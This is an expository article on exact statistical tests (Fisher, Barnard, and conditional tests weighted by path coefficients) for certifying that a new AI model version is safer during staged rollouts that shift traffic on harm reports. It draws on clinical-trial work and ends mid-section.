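# Exact tests for staged AI model rollouts that shift traffic on delayed harm reports

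## Staged rollouts, harm reports and the risk of a false safety claim

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a new version of software to a small share of users, watches what happens, and then raises the share, holds it or withdraws the version. Engineers also call this a phased release or a canary release. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) gives an example schedule from the ride-hailing company Uber, in which a feature reaches 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users in five one-day stages.

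AI developers can release models the same way. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes an oversight system for business AI in which a new version takes perhaps ten percent of live traffic while the old one serves the rest. The system moves all traffic to the new version if its measured results hold up over a monitoring window, and rolls it back automatically if they get worse. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, also recommends staged release with automatic rollback triggers for AI agents. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that canary methods were developed for ordinary software, and that few people have formally analyzed how they behave when the new version is a model and the incoming data are drifting.

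The running example is a chat model whose old and new versions serve users at the same time. Each arriving user gets one version at random, and the developer updates the new version's share of users as harm reports come in.

An *exposure* is one randomized unit served by one version. The unit is usually a user, though some systems randomize conversations. A *harm report* is a record, from a user, a reviewer or an automated grader, that an exposure led to a harm the developer had defined. Automated graders already work at scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking model to label real ChatGPT responses for 20 categories of misbehaviour and obtained a rate for each model version. For GPT-5.4, the rate of a behaviour they call calculator hacking was 35.2 per 100,000. Graders make mistakes, so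 a "harm rate" measured this way is strictly a rate of harm reports.

An *allocation rule* is the written function that turns the data so far into the next traffic split. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents one for phased releases. The developer sets a limit on the total damage the new version may do and a small acceptable probability of exceeding it. At each stage, the algorithm assigns as many users as possible to the new version, up to half of that stage's users, while keeping the risk of exceeding the damage limit within the accepted probability. This guarantee covers damage during the release, but it does not bound the chance of declaring a worse version safer, which is the error that exact tests control.

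Baas, Jacko and Villar (2024), in *Exact Statistical Analysis for Response-Adaptive Clinical Trials*, call an allocation procedure *response-adaptive* if at least one participant's assignment depends on earlier outcomes. Apple's App Store offers a seven-day phased release on a fixed schedule, which is not response-adaptive. Adding an automatic rollback after too many harm reports would be enough to make it response-adaptive, because some sequences of outcomes would then reduce the new version's share to zero.

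### What a false certification is

Suppose the developer wants to be able to say, at the end, that the new version is safer. Write $\theta_O$ and $\theta_N$ for the probabilities that an exposure to the old or the new version leads to a harm report. The *null hypothesis* is the claim that the developer has to overturn:

$$H_0: \theta_N \geq \theta_O$$

The null hypothesis is that the new version is no safer than the old one. Rejecting it when it is true is a *type I error*. In a rollout, this error is a *false certification*, meaning that the developer declares the new version safer when its harm rate is equal to or higher than the old one's.

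The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the new version as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis that the new version is no safer. Where that probability depends on unknown rates, the p-value is an upper bound on it. The developer picks a level in advance, commonly 5% or 2.5%, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below that level. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists.

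Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, count at least four meanings of "exact". In the sense that matters for a safety claim, an *exact test* has a type I error rate of at most the stated level at the actual sample size. The rate can be well below that level. Many common tests give a weaker guarantee because they rely on approximations that become accurate only as the sample grows, and these may be far from accurate in a rollout with a handful of harms.

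The monitoring test that Zhao and colleagues use has the null hypothesis that the two groups have the same average result. It raises an alert when the data contradict this, and otherwise the rollout continues. A bad version can therefore reach every user because the early stages were too small to expose it, so completing the rollout is not evidence that the new version is safer. To show that it is safer, the developer has to test the null hypothesis that it is not.

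### Fisher's test: fix the number of harms

In the simplest case, the developer decides beforehand to give each version to ten users, and five users report harm, all on the old version.

| | Harm report | No harm report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| New version | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

If both versions have the same harm rate $\theta$, the probability of this table depends on $\theta$, which is unknown and which the null hypothesis doesn't specify. The statistician Ronald Fisher solved this by comparing the table only with tables that have the same totals, or *margins*, which here are ten users per version, five harms and fifteen non-harms.

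This removes the unknown rate. Under a common harm rate, any particular set of five users out of the twenty has probability $\theta^5(1-\theta)^{15}$ of being the ones who report harm, whichever five they are. Given that there were five harms in all, every set of five is therefore equally likely. There are $\binom{20}{5} = 15{,}504$ such sets, and $\binom{10}{5} = 252$ of them lie entirely among the old version's ten users. No result could favour the new version more, so the one-sided p-value is

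$$p = \frac{252}{15{,}504} \approx 0.016$$

In general, with $n_O$ and $n_N$ exposures and $h$ harms in total, the probability that exactly $k$ of them fall on the new version is

$$\frac{\binom{n_N}{k}\binom{n_O}{h-k}}{\binom{n_O+n_N}{h}}$$

and the p-value adds this up over every $k$ no larger than the observed one. The calculation assumes equal harm rates, but it also covers the case in which the new version is worse, since a result this favourable would then be even less likely.

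The developer can reject at the 5% level here. If one of the five harms had fallen on the new version, the p-value would have been $(252 + 2{,}100)/15{,}504$, or about 0.15. No possible result gives a p-value between 0.016 and 0.15, so with five harms, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has an actual error rate of 1.6%. With three harms in total, the test can never reject, because even the most lopsided table gives a p-value of 0.105.

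Statisticians call this conservatism, and it reduces the test's power. Suppose a new version never causes harm and the old one causes it in 5% of exposures. With ten users on each version, Fisher's test at the 5% level rejects only if there are at least four harms on the old version, which would happen in about one rollout in a thousand.

### Barnard's test: cover every common harm rate

*A New Test for 2 × 2 Tables* (Barnard, 1945) proposed an alternative, and *Significance Tests for 2x2 Tables* (Barnard, 1947) developed it for samples from two populations. Barnard's approach fixes only the group sizes, because the developer chose to give each version ten users but did not choose the number of harms, which happened to be five. It then considers every result that could have occurred with those group sizes. Each version could have had zero to ten harms, so there are $11 \times 11 = 121$ possible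 results.

Two things then need settling. One is an ordering, a rule for which of those results count as at least as favourable to the new version as the observed one. A simple choice is the difference between the two observed harm rates. Barnard required any ordering to meet a common-sense condition: an extra harm on the old version, or one harm fewer on the new version, must never weaken the case for the new version. The other is the unknown $\theta$. Here the test takes the worst case:

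$$p = \max_{\theta} P_\theta(\text{a result at least as favourable to the new version})$$

When results for the table above are ordered by the difference in harm rates, the favourable ones have at least five more harms on the old version than on the new one. If both versions had a harm rate of 25%, the pooled rate in the data, the probability of such a result would be about 0.009. The p-value is the highest this probability can reach, which is 0.021, at a common rate of 50%. That rate is absurdly high for a released chat model, but the guarantee covers it too, so the developer gets a larger p-value than the pooled rate would give.

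How a test orders the possible results can matter more than the choice between the two approaches. Boschloo's test, from 1970, is an unconditional test in Barnard's sense that ranks the possible results by their Fisher p-values. On the same table it gives a p-value of about 0.006, compared with 0.016 for Fisher's test. Fay and Hunsberger explain that Boschloo's test is uniformly more powerful than Fisher's.

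Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*, nevertheless defended Fisher's version of the test forcefully. He argued that critics attacked it mainly because they were uncritically attached to fixed significance levels and refused to accept the case for conditioning on the margins. Roughly, the case is that the total number of harms carries almost no information about which model version is safer, so it should not affect the test's answer. Most discussants of the paper agreed, including Barnard himself.

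The objection to fixed significance levels is weaker for a rollout than for science. A scientist can report a p-value of 0.06 and let readers interpret it, but a developer has to decide whether to proceed with a release, and needs a threshold to promise a maximum rate of false certifications. Baas and colleagues point out that treating the total number of events as random makes sense when participants are a sample from a much larger population, as early rollout users are. But a conditional test controls the error rate whether the total is random or fixed. Under a fixed split, either a conditional or an unconditional test can support a valid certificate, so the choice depends on power and computing time.

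### When the same data steer the traffic

The idea of allocating treatments according to earlier outcomes predates both of Barnard's papers. Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, showed how to calculate, from small samples, the probability that one treatment is better than another. He suggested allocating patients according to that probability, a method now known as Thompson sampling. A cruder family of methods, the play-the-winner rules, followed in the 1950s and 1960s. Sobel and Weiss (1969), in *Play-the-Winner Sampling for Selecting the Better of Two Binomial Populations*, describe the rule as staying with the same treatment after a success and switching after a failure. If a harm report counts as a failure, this means sending users to one version until someone reports harm, then switching to the other. Wei and Durham added randomization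 in 1978, and clinical trials began to use the randomized rule in the 1980s.

If we start by assuming that every harm rate is equally plausible for each version, the data from the twenty users above give a 0.994 probability that the new version has the lower rate. Thompson's rule would therefore assign 99.4% of the next users to the new version, based on the same table that produced a p-value of 0.016.

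Shifting traffic to the new version after it shows fewer harm reports means fewer people are harmed during the rollout, if that version really is safer. If the early result was luck, the developer can use the same data both to move users to a version that is no safer and to claim wrongly that it is safer. Suppose the new version is slightly worse, with a harm rate of 6% against 5%. After 20 users on each version, there is about a 19% chance that the new version has no harm reports and the old one has at least one. An allocation rule based on harm counts would then favour the worse version, causing about 1,000 additional harms for every 100,000 users it moves. A fixed split would leave the traffic unchanged until the final test.

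Steering also reduces the evidence that could correct the mistake. Under the 99.4% split, about six of the next thousand users would get the old version, so an unlucky early record for that version would barely change. As reports of harm from the new version accumulate, they should eventually shift traffic back, but they often arrive late.

Both problems have occurred in clinical trials. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes simulations by Thall and coauthors of two-arm trials with at most 200 patients. Thompson sampling had up to a 43% chance of assigning over 20 more patients to the inferior treatment than to the better one. Robertson and colleagues caution that other allocation rules can behave quite differently. The best-known real case is a 1985 trial of ECMO, a form of life support for newborns with failing lungs, which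 used the randomized play-the-winner rule. Eleven babies received ECMO and all survived; one received the conventional treatment and died. That death was the trial's only evidence about the conventional treatment, and the controversy led to a second trial with fixed randomization.

Neither Fisher's count nor Barnard's worst case above allows for any of this. Fisher's test gets 252 out of 15,504 by treating every placement of the five harms as equally likely, which is correct only if earlier harms didn't affect later assignments. Baas and colleagues found a response-adaptive design under which Fisher's test exceeds its stated error rate. Large-sample tests can do much worse. *A Computational Method for Type I Error Rate Control* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2025) cites a case with 50 participants in which the type I error rate of such a test reached 82.2%.

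## How traffic shifting changes the probabilities behind a test

When earlier harm reports affect which model later users get, the possible placements of the harms are no longer equally likely. Fisher's test assumes they are, and a test that makes this assumption can reject a true null hypothesis much too often. A valid test must use the probability of each final table under the developer's allocation rule. That probability separates into a part that depends on the rule and a part that depends on the unknown harm rates, and a computer can calculate the first part exactly.

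### Group sizes that depend on outcomes

*A simulation study for comparing testing statistics in response-adaptive randomization* (Gu and Lee, 2010) lists three standard models for a two-by-two table: Fisher's, Barnard's, and one in which the group sizes are also random but each user has the same fixed probability of getting a given version. None fits a rollout that shifts traffic, because that probability then changes with the harms.

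When a rule moves users away from whichever version has more harm reports, the final split is evidence about the harms. A version that ends up with very few users probably had a harm report early on. Fisher's p-value is calculated as if the group sizes were fixed in advance, so it measures how surprising a harm would be in such a small group, even though the harm is probably why the group is small.

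Shifting traffic away from a version that has bad luck early also distorts the observed rates. Suppose both versions cause harm in 2% of exposures, and one of the old version's first five users reports harm, so its observed rate is 20%. Under an even split, the old version might serve another 495 users, about ten of whom would report harm, and its observed rate would fall to about 2.2%. If the rule instead moves all traffic away after the fifth user, the old version's observed rate stays at 20%. The new version keeps receiving users and its observed rate settles near 2%, so the observed rates differ tenfold even though the two versions are equally harmful.

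Robertson and colleagues simulated trials with 654 patients in which one treatment succeeded 35% of the time and the other 25%. One of their rules, the forward-looking Gittins index, is designed to maximise successes over the whole trial. On average, it assigned about 511 more patients to the better treatment than to the worse one. But in 2.5% of the trials, the better treatment received no more than about 18 of the 654 patients. A rule that does very well on average can still get stuck on the wrong version, and the trial then gathers almost no data that could reveal the mistake.

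Robertson and colleagues explain that standard tests remain valid in the limit of large samples if each treatment's share of the patients settles to a constant strictly between 0 and 1. A staged rollout is meant to end with one version serving everyone, which violates this condition. The developer could restore the condition by keeping a minimum share for each version, but still couldn't tell from this result how many users are enough.

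### How large the error can get

The 82.2% error rate mentioned above comes from Pin, Villar and Rosenberger (2025), in *Revisiting Optimal Proportions for Binary Responses*. They simulated trials with 50 participants and analysed them with the Wald test, which divides the difference between the two observed rates by its estimated standard error. In terms of harms, the statistic is

$$Z = \frac{\hat\theta_O - \hat\theta_N}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat\theta_O(1-\hat\theta_O)}{n_O} + \dfrac{\hat\theta_N(1-\hat\theta_N)}{n_N}}}$$

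where $\hat\theta_O$ and $\hat\theta_N$ are the observed harm rates. The usual two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when $Z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The allocation rule aimed at the split that gives this test the most power, known as Neyman allocation. It gives each version a share in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcomes, so the new version's target share is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\theta_N(1-\theta_N)}}{\sqrt{\theta_O(1-\theta_O)} + \sqrt{\theta_N(1-\theta_N)}}$$

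with the current estimates in place of the true rates. When both treatments had a success rate of 20%, the test rejected in 82.2% of trials. With a coin flip for every participant it rejected in 5.9%. Swapping successes and failures changes neither the rule nor the size of the statistic, so a common harm rate of 20% should give about the same result, and in the simulations it gave 82.1%. Only rejections that favour the new version would be false certifications, which is roughly half of them.

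The formulas explain most of this. Each simulated trial began with two participants per treatment. Suppose the new version's two users report no harm, while some of the old version's users report harm and others don't. The new version's estimated standard deviation is then zero, so its target share is zero, and under the targeting method that Pin and colleagues used, no later user gets it. The other 48 users all get the old version. If ten of them report harm, the observed rates are 0% and 20.8%. Since the new version adds nothing to the estimated standard error, $Z$ is 3.55 and the test rejects decisively. In effect, the test treats two harm-free users as proof that the new version's harm rate is exactly zero. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.64 for the same table.

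Such starts are common. With a harm rate of 20%, the first two users of at least one version will have identical outcomes about 90% of the time. In this example, the rule permanently reduced a version's traffic because of early good luck, whereas a rule that avoids harm would do so because of early bad luck.

Pin and colleagues also sampled both treatments equally for as long as one of the estimated variances was zero. This reduced the error rate from 82.2% to 8.2%, which supports the explanation, but it also removed most of the adaptation. A longer equal-split phase also reduced the error rate, but adding participants afterwards could raise it. With six participants per treatment at the start and a common harm rate of 10%, the error rate was 51.7% in trials of 50 and 76.2% in trials of 200. When one treatment's data have stopped changing, adding participants to the other makes the comparison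 look more certain.

The type I error rate can also be too high when harm is rare and the sample is large. In CALISTO, a trial of an anti-clotting drug, 5.9% of placebo patients and 0.9% of treated patients died or had a clotting complication. When Pin and colleagues redesigned the trial with Neyman allocation and 1,502 participants, the type I error rate was 95.9%, compared with 5% when coin flips assigned the treatment.

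These figures apply to one combination of rule and test, and they do not predict what would happen in a typical rollout. Neyman allocation sends more users to the version whose harm rate is closer to 50%. When harms are rare, that is the more harmful version, so few developers would want the rule. Pin and colleagues also simulated a rule that minimises failures for a given level of power. When both versions had a harm rate of 10%, its error rate was 5.1%, but this rose to 10.6% at a harm rate of 20% and 17.8% at 30%. They also derived new target splits for a different test, which controlled the error rate over about 90% of the range of shared harm rates. That is a large improvement, but an exact test must control the error rate over the whole range.

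The method of steering traffic towards the target also matters. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that 50 to 100 participants are enough for standard tests under the doubly adaptive biased coin design, which corrects the split when it strays from the target. In *A Computational Method for Type I Error Rate Control*, Baas and colleagues assigned six participants to each treatment, then used this design to aim at Neyman allocation. The Wald test's type I error rate still reached about 15% when both treatments had the same rate, near 0 or 1, with either 50 or 250 participants. They suggest that the target is too sensitive at such rates. If the observed harm rates are 50% and 48%, the target is an even split, but if they are 3% and 1%, also two percentage points apart, the target assigns 63% of users to the version with the higher rate.

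A harm-avoiding rollout more closely resembles the randomized dynamic programming rule that Baas and colleagues studied in *Exact Statistical Analysis*. Dynamic programming works backward from the last participant to find the assignments with the best expected outcomes. The randomized form never gives either treatment more than a 90% chance. For this rule and for a fixed even split, they calculated how large the Wald statistic has to be before a test can reject and still keep its type I error rate at or below 5% for every common rate:

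| Participants | Randomized dynamic programming | Fixed even split |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.095 | 2.066 |
| 240 | 2.103 | 1.978 |
| 960 | 2.100 | 1.970 |

The required value approaches the textbook 1.96 as the trial grows under the even split, but stays near 2.10 under the adaptive rule, even at 960 participants. A developer who used 1.96 with the adaptive rule would have an error rate of up to about 6.5%. The excess is small, but it did not shrink when the trial had sixteen times as many participants.

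When harms were rare, it was Fisher's test that exceeded the 5% limit on the error rate. This matters for a rollout because Fisher's test has a reputation for being conservative, so a developer with few harms might well choose it as the cautious option. To keep its true error rate to 5%, the developer would have to reject only at p-values of about 4.4% or less with 240 participants, and 4.3% or less with 960. At a common harm rate of 10%, the Wald test with 960 participants had an error rate of 4.6%, which is below the limit.

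Researchers have often left such error rates unmeasured. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 health research studies published between 2010 and 2025. Type I error was relevant to 32 of them, of which 29 mentioned it and 23 reported a numerical evaluation. Only three of the 36 used exact or conditional tests. Of the 35 studies where bias in the estimates was relevant, eight reported numbers for it. The review covers only health research, so it can't show how often software companies check their own adaptive experiments.

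Song and colleagues also report that the damage depends on the design. In a simulated trial with 116 participants, a Gittins index rule put 87.9% of them on the better treatment, but power was only 23.7%, compared with 90% under an even split. In another simulated trial, with 600 participants, an adaptive design analyzed with a method built for it raised both power and the share of participants on the better treatment, while the type I error rate stayed at 5.2%.

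### Separating the rule from the harm rates

An exact test starts from the probability of each possible final table. Calculating it requires the rollout's full history, which lists in order the version each user got and whether that user reported harm. Each user contributes two factors to the probability of this history. The first is the probability that the rule assigned that version, given everything that had happened before. The second is the probability of that user's outcome on that version.

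Now collect the factors of each kind. The outcome factors multiply to

$$\theta_O^{h_O}(1-\theta_O)^{n_O-h_O}\;\theta_N^{h_N}(1-\theta_N)^{n_N-h_N}$$

where $h_O$ and $h_N$ are the numbers of harms on each version. This depends only on the final counts, so every history that ends in the same table has the same value. The assignment factors don't contain the harm rates at all, because the rule can use only the data, never the true rates. Adding up all the histories that end in a given table $x$ therefore gives

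$$P(x) = g(x)\;\theta_O^{h_O}(1-\theta_O)^{n_O-h_O}\;\theta_N^{h_N}(1-\theta_N)^{n_N-h_N}$$

The *path coefficient* $g(x)$ is a sum over all histories that end in the table, where each history contributes the product of its assignment probabilities. It isn't a probability and can be larger than 1, because the sum includes histories with different sequences of outcomes.

If both versions have the same harm rate $\theta$, the formula becomes $g(x)\,\theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{n-h}$, where $h$ is the total number of harms among all $n$ users. The probabilities of two tables with the same total number of harms then differ only in the factor $g$. The unknown rate cancels, as it does in Fisher's test, so exact tests can compute p-values from $g$.

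### Four users, one harm

In the smallest rollout where the rule makes a real difference, the first user gets the old version and the second gets the new one. Each later user gets the version with fewer harm reports so far, and a coin flip decides ties. Each user's outcome is known before the next user arrives. After four users, exactly one harm has occurred.

The harm could have happened to any of the four:

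- If it was the first user, the old version has one harm and the new version has none, so the third and fourth users both get the new version. The rollout ends with one harm in one exposure on the old version (1/1) and none in three on the new (0/3). The rule leaves nothing to chance here, so this history contributes 1.
- If it was the second user, the same happens with the versions swapped.
- If it was the third user, a coin flip had assigned that user. With probability 1/2 it was the old version, the fourth user then gets the new one, and the result is old 1/2, new 0/2. With probability 1/2 it is the mirror image.
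- If it was the fourth user, coin flips assigned both the third and fourth users. Each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. They lead to old 1/3, new 0/1; to old 1/2, new 0/2; and to the mirror images of these.

Adding up the contributions gives the path coefficients. The last column shows what the coefficients would be if coin flips assigned the third and fourth users regardless of the harms.

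| Old version | New version | $g$, shifting traffic | $g$, coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | 0/3 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 0/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 0/1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 0/1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 0/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 0/3 | 1/1 | 1 | 1/4 |

Both columns add up to 4 because the single harm has four possible positions, and for each position the probabilities of all possible assignments add up to 1. In general, the coefficients of all tables with $h$ harms among $n$ users add up to $\binom{n}{h}$, which is a useful check on any calculation of $g$.

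Suppose the rollout ended with one user on the old version and three on the new. The two tables in the list with that split have coefficients 1 and 1/4, so the probability that the single harm fell on the old version is $1/(1+\tfrac14) = 0.8$. Fisher's test gives 0.25, because one of the four users had the old version. If coin flips had assigned the users, the coefficients would be 1/4 and 3/4, and that value would be correct. For an even split, both methods give each version a probability of 0.5, even when the rule shifts traffic.

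The same table shows the starvation effect. One user in four reported harm, but the old version's observed harm rate, averaged over the six tables with weights $g$, is 36%. By symmetry, so is the new version's. If coin flips assigned the users, both averages would be 25%. An early harm stops a version from receiving more users while its observed rate is high, and an early run without harms brings it more users.

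No test would reject anything with one harm among four users, but the error grows quickly. Suppose the same rule runs for 20 users, and only the first reports harm, leaving the old version with 1/1 and the new version with 0/19. Fisher's one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, just low enough to certify the new version at the 5% level. The only other table with this split and a single harm is old 0/1, new 1/19. It arises only if 18 coin flips in a row pick the new version and the last user reports the harm, because any earlier harm would have sent the next user back to the old version. Its coefficient is $2^{-18}$, about four in a million. Given the split and the single harm, the harm was therefore almost certain to fall on the old version, so the table is no evidence that the new version is safer.

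The type I error rate of a test is the total probability of all the tables for which it rejects. With a common harm rate of 5%, this table occurs in about 1.9% of rollouts, so it doesn't push the overall error rate above 5% by itself.

The ECMO trial, with twelve babies and one death, produced a table of the same shape, for which Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1/12, or about 0.083. The randomized play-the-winner rule draws each assignment from an urn. As Gu and Lee describe it, a success adds a ball for the same treatment and a failure adds one for the other. If the urn started with one ball for each treatment and each result was known before the next draw, the observed table has a coefficient of 0.239, and the only other table with the same split and one death has a coefficient of 0.628. Given that split and one death, the probability that the death was on the conventional treatment was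 therefore 0.28, more than three times Fisher's figure.

### Computing the coefficient without listing every history

Listing every history soon becomes impossible as the number of users grows. Each user has two possible versions and two possible outcomes, so 50 users could have up to $4^{50}$ histories, or about $10^{30}$, but only 23,426 different final tables. It is much easier to update the probabilities of the tables one user at a time.

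Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the next user gets the old version when the current table is $x$. A table with $n$ users can come from at most four tables with $n-1$ users, because the last user had either the old version or the new one, and either did or didn't report harm. Write each table as $(h_O, n_O; h_N, n_N)$. The coefficient starts at 1 for the empty table and then follows the recursion

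$$\begin{aligned} g(h_O, n_O; h_N, n_N) ={} & r(a)\,g(a) + r(b)\,g(b) \\ & + (1-r(c))\,g(c) + (1-r(d))\,g(d) \end{aligned}$$

where

- $a = (h_O-1,\, n_O-1;\, h_N,\, n_N)$, when the last user had the old version and reported harm
- $b = (h_O,\, n_O-1;\, h_N,\, n_N)$, when the last user had the old version and did not
- $c = (h_O,\, n_O;\, h_N-1,\, n_N-1)$, when the last user had the new version and reported harm
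- $d = (h_O,\, n_O;\, h_N,\, n_N-1)$, when the last user had the new version and did not.

Impossible tables count as zero.

In the example, the recursion gives old 1/2, new 0/2 a coefficient of 3/4, as before. Old 0/1, new 0/2 has a coefficient of 1/2, and a coin flip must then choose the old version, so this route adds 1/4. The route from old 1/1, new 0/2 adds nothing because the rule never picks the old version there. Old 1/2, new 0/1 has a coefficient of 1/2, and the rule always picks the new version next, so this route adds 1/2. The fourth route is impossible because it would need a negative number of harms.

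Rollouts usually update the split after a whole group of users, called a *block*, and not after each one. Baas and colleagues give the recursion in a form that covers this. Let $\Delta n_O$ and $\Delta h_O$ be the exposures and harms that a block adds to the old version, and likewise for the new one. Then

$$g_t(x_t) = \sum_{x_{t-1}} \binom{\Delta n_O}{\Delta h_O}\binom{\Delta n_N}{\Delta h_N}\; q(x_{t-1}, x_t)\; g_{t-1}(x_{t-1})$$

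Here $t$ counts the updates, and $q$ is the probability that the rule splits the block in the way that leads from $x_{t-1}$ to $x_t$. The binomial coefficients count the ways the block's harms could have fallen among the users who had each version.

The value of $q$ depends on how the system assigns users within a block. If each of $b$ users independently gets the old version with probability $r$, then $q$ is the binomial probability $\binom{b}{\Delta n_O} r^{\Delta n_O}(1-r)^{\Delta n_N}$. Baas and colleagues use a design that keeps the split in each block as close as possible to the target. With 30 users and a target of 62% on the old version, the target is 18.6 users, so the design assigns 19 users to the old version with probability 0.6 and 18 with probability 0.4.

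Blocks change the coefficients, so the analysis has to use the same blocks as the rollout. If the four-user example runs in two blocks of two, the first block puts one user on each version. The second puts both users on the version with fewer harms, or one on each if there is a tie. With one harm in total, old 1/1, new 0/3 still has a coefficient of 1, but old 0/1, new 1/3 can no longer occur, because the new version gets three users only if the harm in the first block was on the old version. With a second harm, the coefficient can be larger. After old 1/1, new 0/1, the next two users get the new version, and if one of them reports harm, it could be either, so old 1/1, new 1/3 has a binomial coefficient of 2.

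### When the recursion applies

The recursion requires a summary of the data, which Baas and colleagues call the state. The state must include the harms and exposures for each version, and the final state must contain enough information to carry out the test. The probability of the next state must depend only on the current one, which makes the sequence of states a *Markov chain*. This probability must also factor into $q$, which comes from the rule alone, and binomial outcome probabilities, which come from the harm rates. The number of users between updates must be fixed in advance.

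For many rules, the table of counts is a sufficient state. Thompson sampling is one, because its probability that one version is better depends only on the counts. Play-the-winner needs more information. If the old version has one harm in two exposures, the next assignment depends on which of the two users reported it, and the counts don't show this. The missing information can be added to the state, as Baas and colleagues did for a 1993 trial of two anti-clotting treatments in 327 surgical patients. The trial kept assigning the same treatment until a patient had an adverse event or 15 patients in a row had received it, so their state also recorded the current treatment and the length of the current run. They handle a known, fixed delay in outcomes similarly, by adding the assignments that are still waiting for a result.

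A developer can satisfy most of these conditions by writing down the allocation rule before the rollout and letting software apply it. If an engineer looks at a dashboard and lowers the new version's share by hand, nobody can say what the engineer would have done with different data, so $q$ is unknown and $g$ cannot be computed.

The formula above also assumes that each version has a constant harm rate and that users' outcomes are independent. Baas and colleagues prove that the same $g$ applies under the weaker assumption that outcomes are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability does not change when the users are reordered. The expression with the harm rates is then averaged over possible rates. A harm rate that drifts during the rollout still violates this assumption, because early and late users are no longer interchangeable.

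Baas and colleagues trace the basic idea to a 1990 paper by Wei, Smythe, Lin and Park, who described the randomized play-the-winner rule as a Markov chain of counts and proposed conditional and unconditional exact tests for adaptive trials. Their examples had at most 20 participants. The idea seems to have spread slowly, since two decades later Gu and Lee wrote that unconditional exact tests were not available for adaptive randomization and recommended corrected large-sample tests instead. In 2013, Yi published the formula that separates $g$ from the outcome probabilities when outcomes are independent, and applied it to trials with up to 85 participants. Baas, Jacko and Villar extended it to blocks, fixed delays, early stopping and exchangeable outcomes, and calculated tests for up to 960 participants on an ordinary computer.

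The network algorithm that Wei and coauthors used, first developed for randomization tests, normally computes the full probability of each table, which requires choosing a harm rate first. Baas and colleagues point out that the newer method computes only $g$. This accounts for part of the gain, because the test has to hold for every harm rate, and the developer can run the recursion once for a given allocation rule and reuse the result for all of them.

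## Exact tests that condition on the number of harms

Like Fisher's test, a conditional exact test removes the unknown common harm rate by comparing the observed table only with tables that have the same number of harms. But it weights those tables by their path coefficients to account for how the rollout moved traffic.

### Cancelling the unknown rate

If both versions have the harm rate $\theta$, a table $x$ with $h$ harms among $n$ users has probability $g(x)\,\theta^h(1-\theta)^{n-h}$. The probability of getting $h$ harms at all, in whatever table, is $\binom{n}{h}\theta^h(1-\theta)^{n-h}$, because moving users between two equally harmful versions doesn't change how many of them report harm. Dividing one by the other gives the expression that Baas and colleagues use in *A Computational Method for Type I Error Rate Control*:

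$$P(x \mid h) = \frac{g(x)}{\binom{n}{h}}$$

The factors containing $\theta$ cancel. In the four-user rollout with one harm, the binomial coefficient is 4, so each table's probability is its path coefficient divided by 4. To get one-sided p-values, we rank the tables by the old version's observed harm rate minus the new version's, then add up the probabilities starting from the largest difference.

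| Old version | New version | Rate difference | Probability given one harm | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | 0/3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0/2 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.4375 |
| 1/3 | 0/1 | 0.33 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |
| 0/1 | 1/3 | −0.33 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 0/2 | 1/2 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| 0/3 | 1/1 | −1 | 0.25 | 1 |

If coin flips had assigned the third and fourth users, the top table would have a coefficient of 1/4 and a p-value of 0.0625. Shifting traffic makes that table four times as likely when the versions are equally harmful, which raises the p-value to 0.25.

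### Why the error rate stays within the limit

For a real rollout, the developer chooses a statistic $T$ that is larger for results more favourable to the new version, such as the rate difference above. Each possible number of harms then gets its own critical value:

$$c(h) = \min\Bigl\{c : \sum_{x:\,h(x)=h,\;T(x)\ge c} \frac{g(x)}{\binom{n}{h}} \le \alpha\Bigr\}$$

The test rejects if $T$ is at least $c(h)$, which is the same as rejecting if the p-value is at most $\alpha$. If even the largest possible value of $T$ has null probability above $\alpha$ given $h$ harms, $c(h)$ is infinite and the test cannot reject. In the four-user rollout, the smallest p-value for one harm is 0.25, so the test cannot reject at the 5% level. A rollout with $n$ users has $n+1$ critical values. The developer can calculate all of them before the first user arrives, because they depend only on the allocation rule,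 the statistic and the level.

The proof that this controls the type I error rate is short. Suppose the versions are equally harmful, and consider only the rollouts that end with $h$ harms. By the choice of $c(h)$, the test rejects in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of them, and this holds separately for every $h$. The overall type I error rate is an average of these fractions, weighted by how likely each number of harms is:

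$$P_\theta(\text{reject}) = \sum_{h=0}^{n} P_\theta(h)\,P(\text{reject}\mid h) \le \alpha$$

The unknown rate affects only the weights, and a weighted average of numbers no larger than $\alpha$ cannot exceed $\alpha$. As Tang, Baas and colleagues (2026) point out in *A burn-in(g) question*, the result holds for any test statistic, although the choice of statistic affects power.

This argument covers only equal harm rates, but a false certification can also happen when the new version is worse. Under an adaptive rule, unlike with fixed groups, a higher harm rate on the new version also changes who gets it. The proof doesn't rule out that this could make certification more likely, though that would be surprising under a sensible harm-avoiding rule. The developer can check by using the same path coefficients to calculate the probability of rejection for any pair of harm rates, including pairs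 in which the new version is worse.

### What the proof needs from the users

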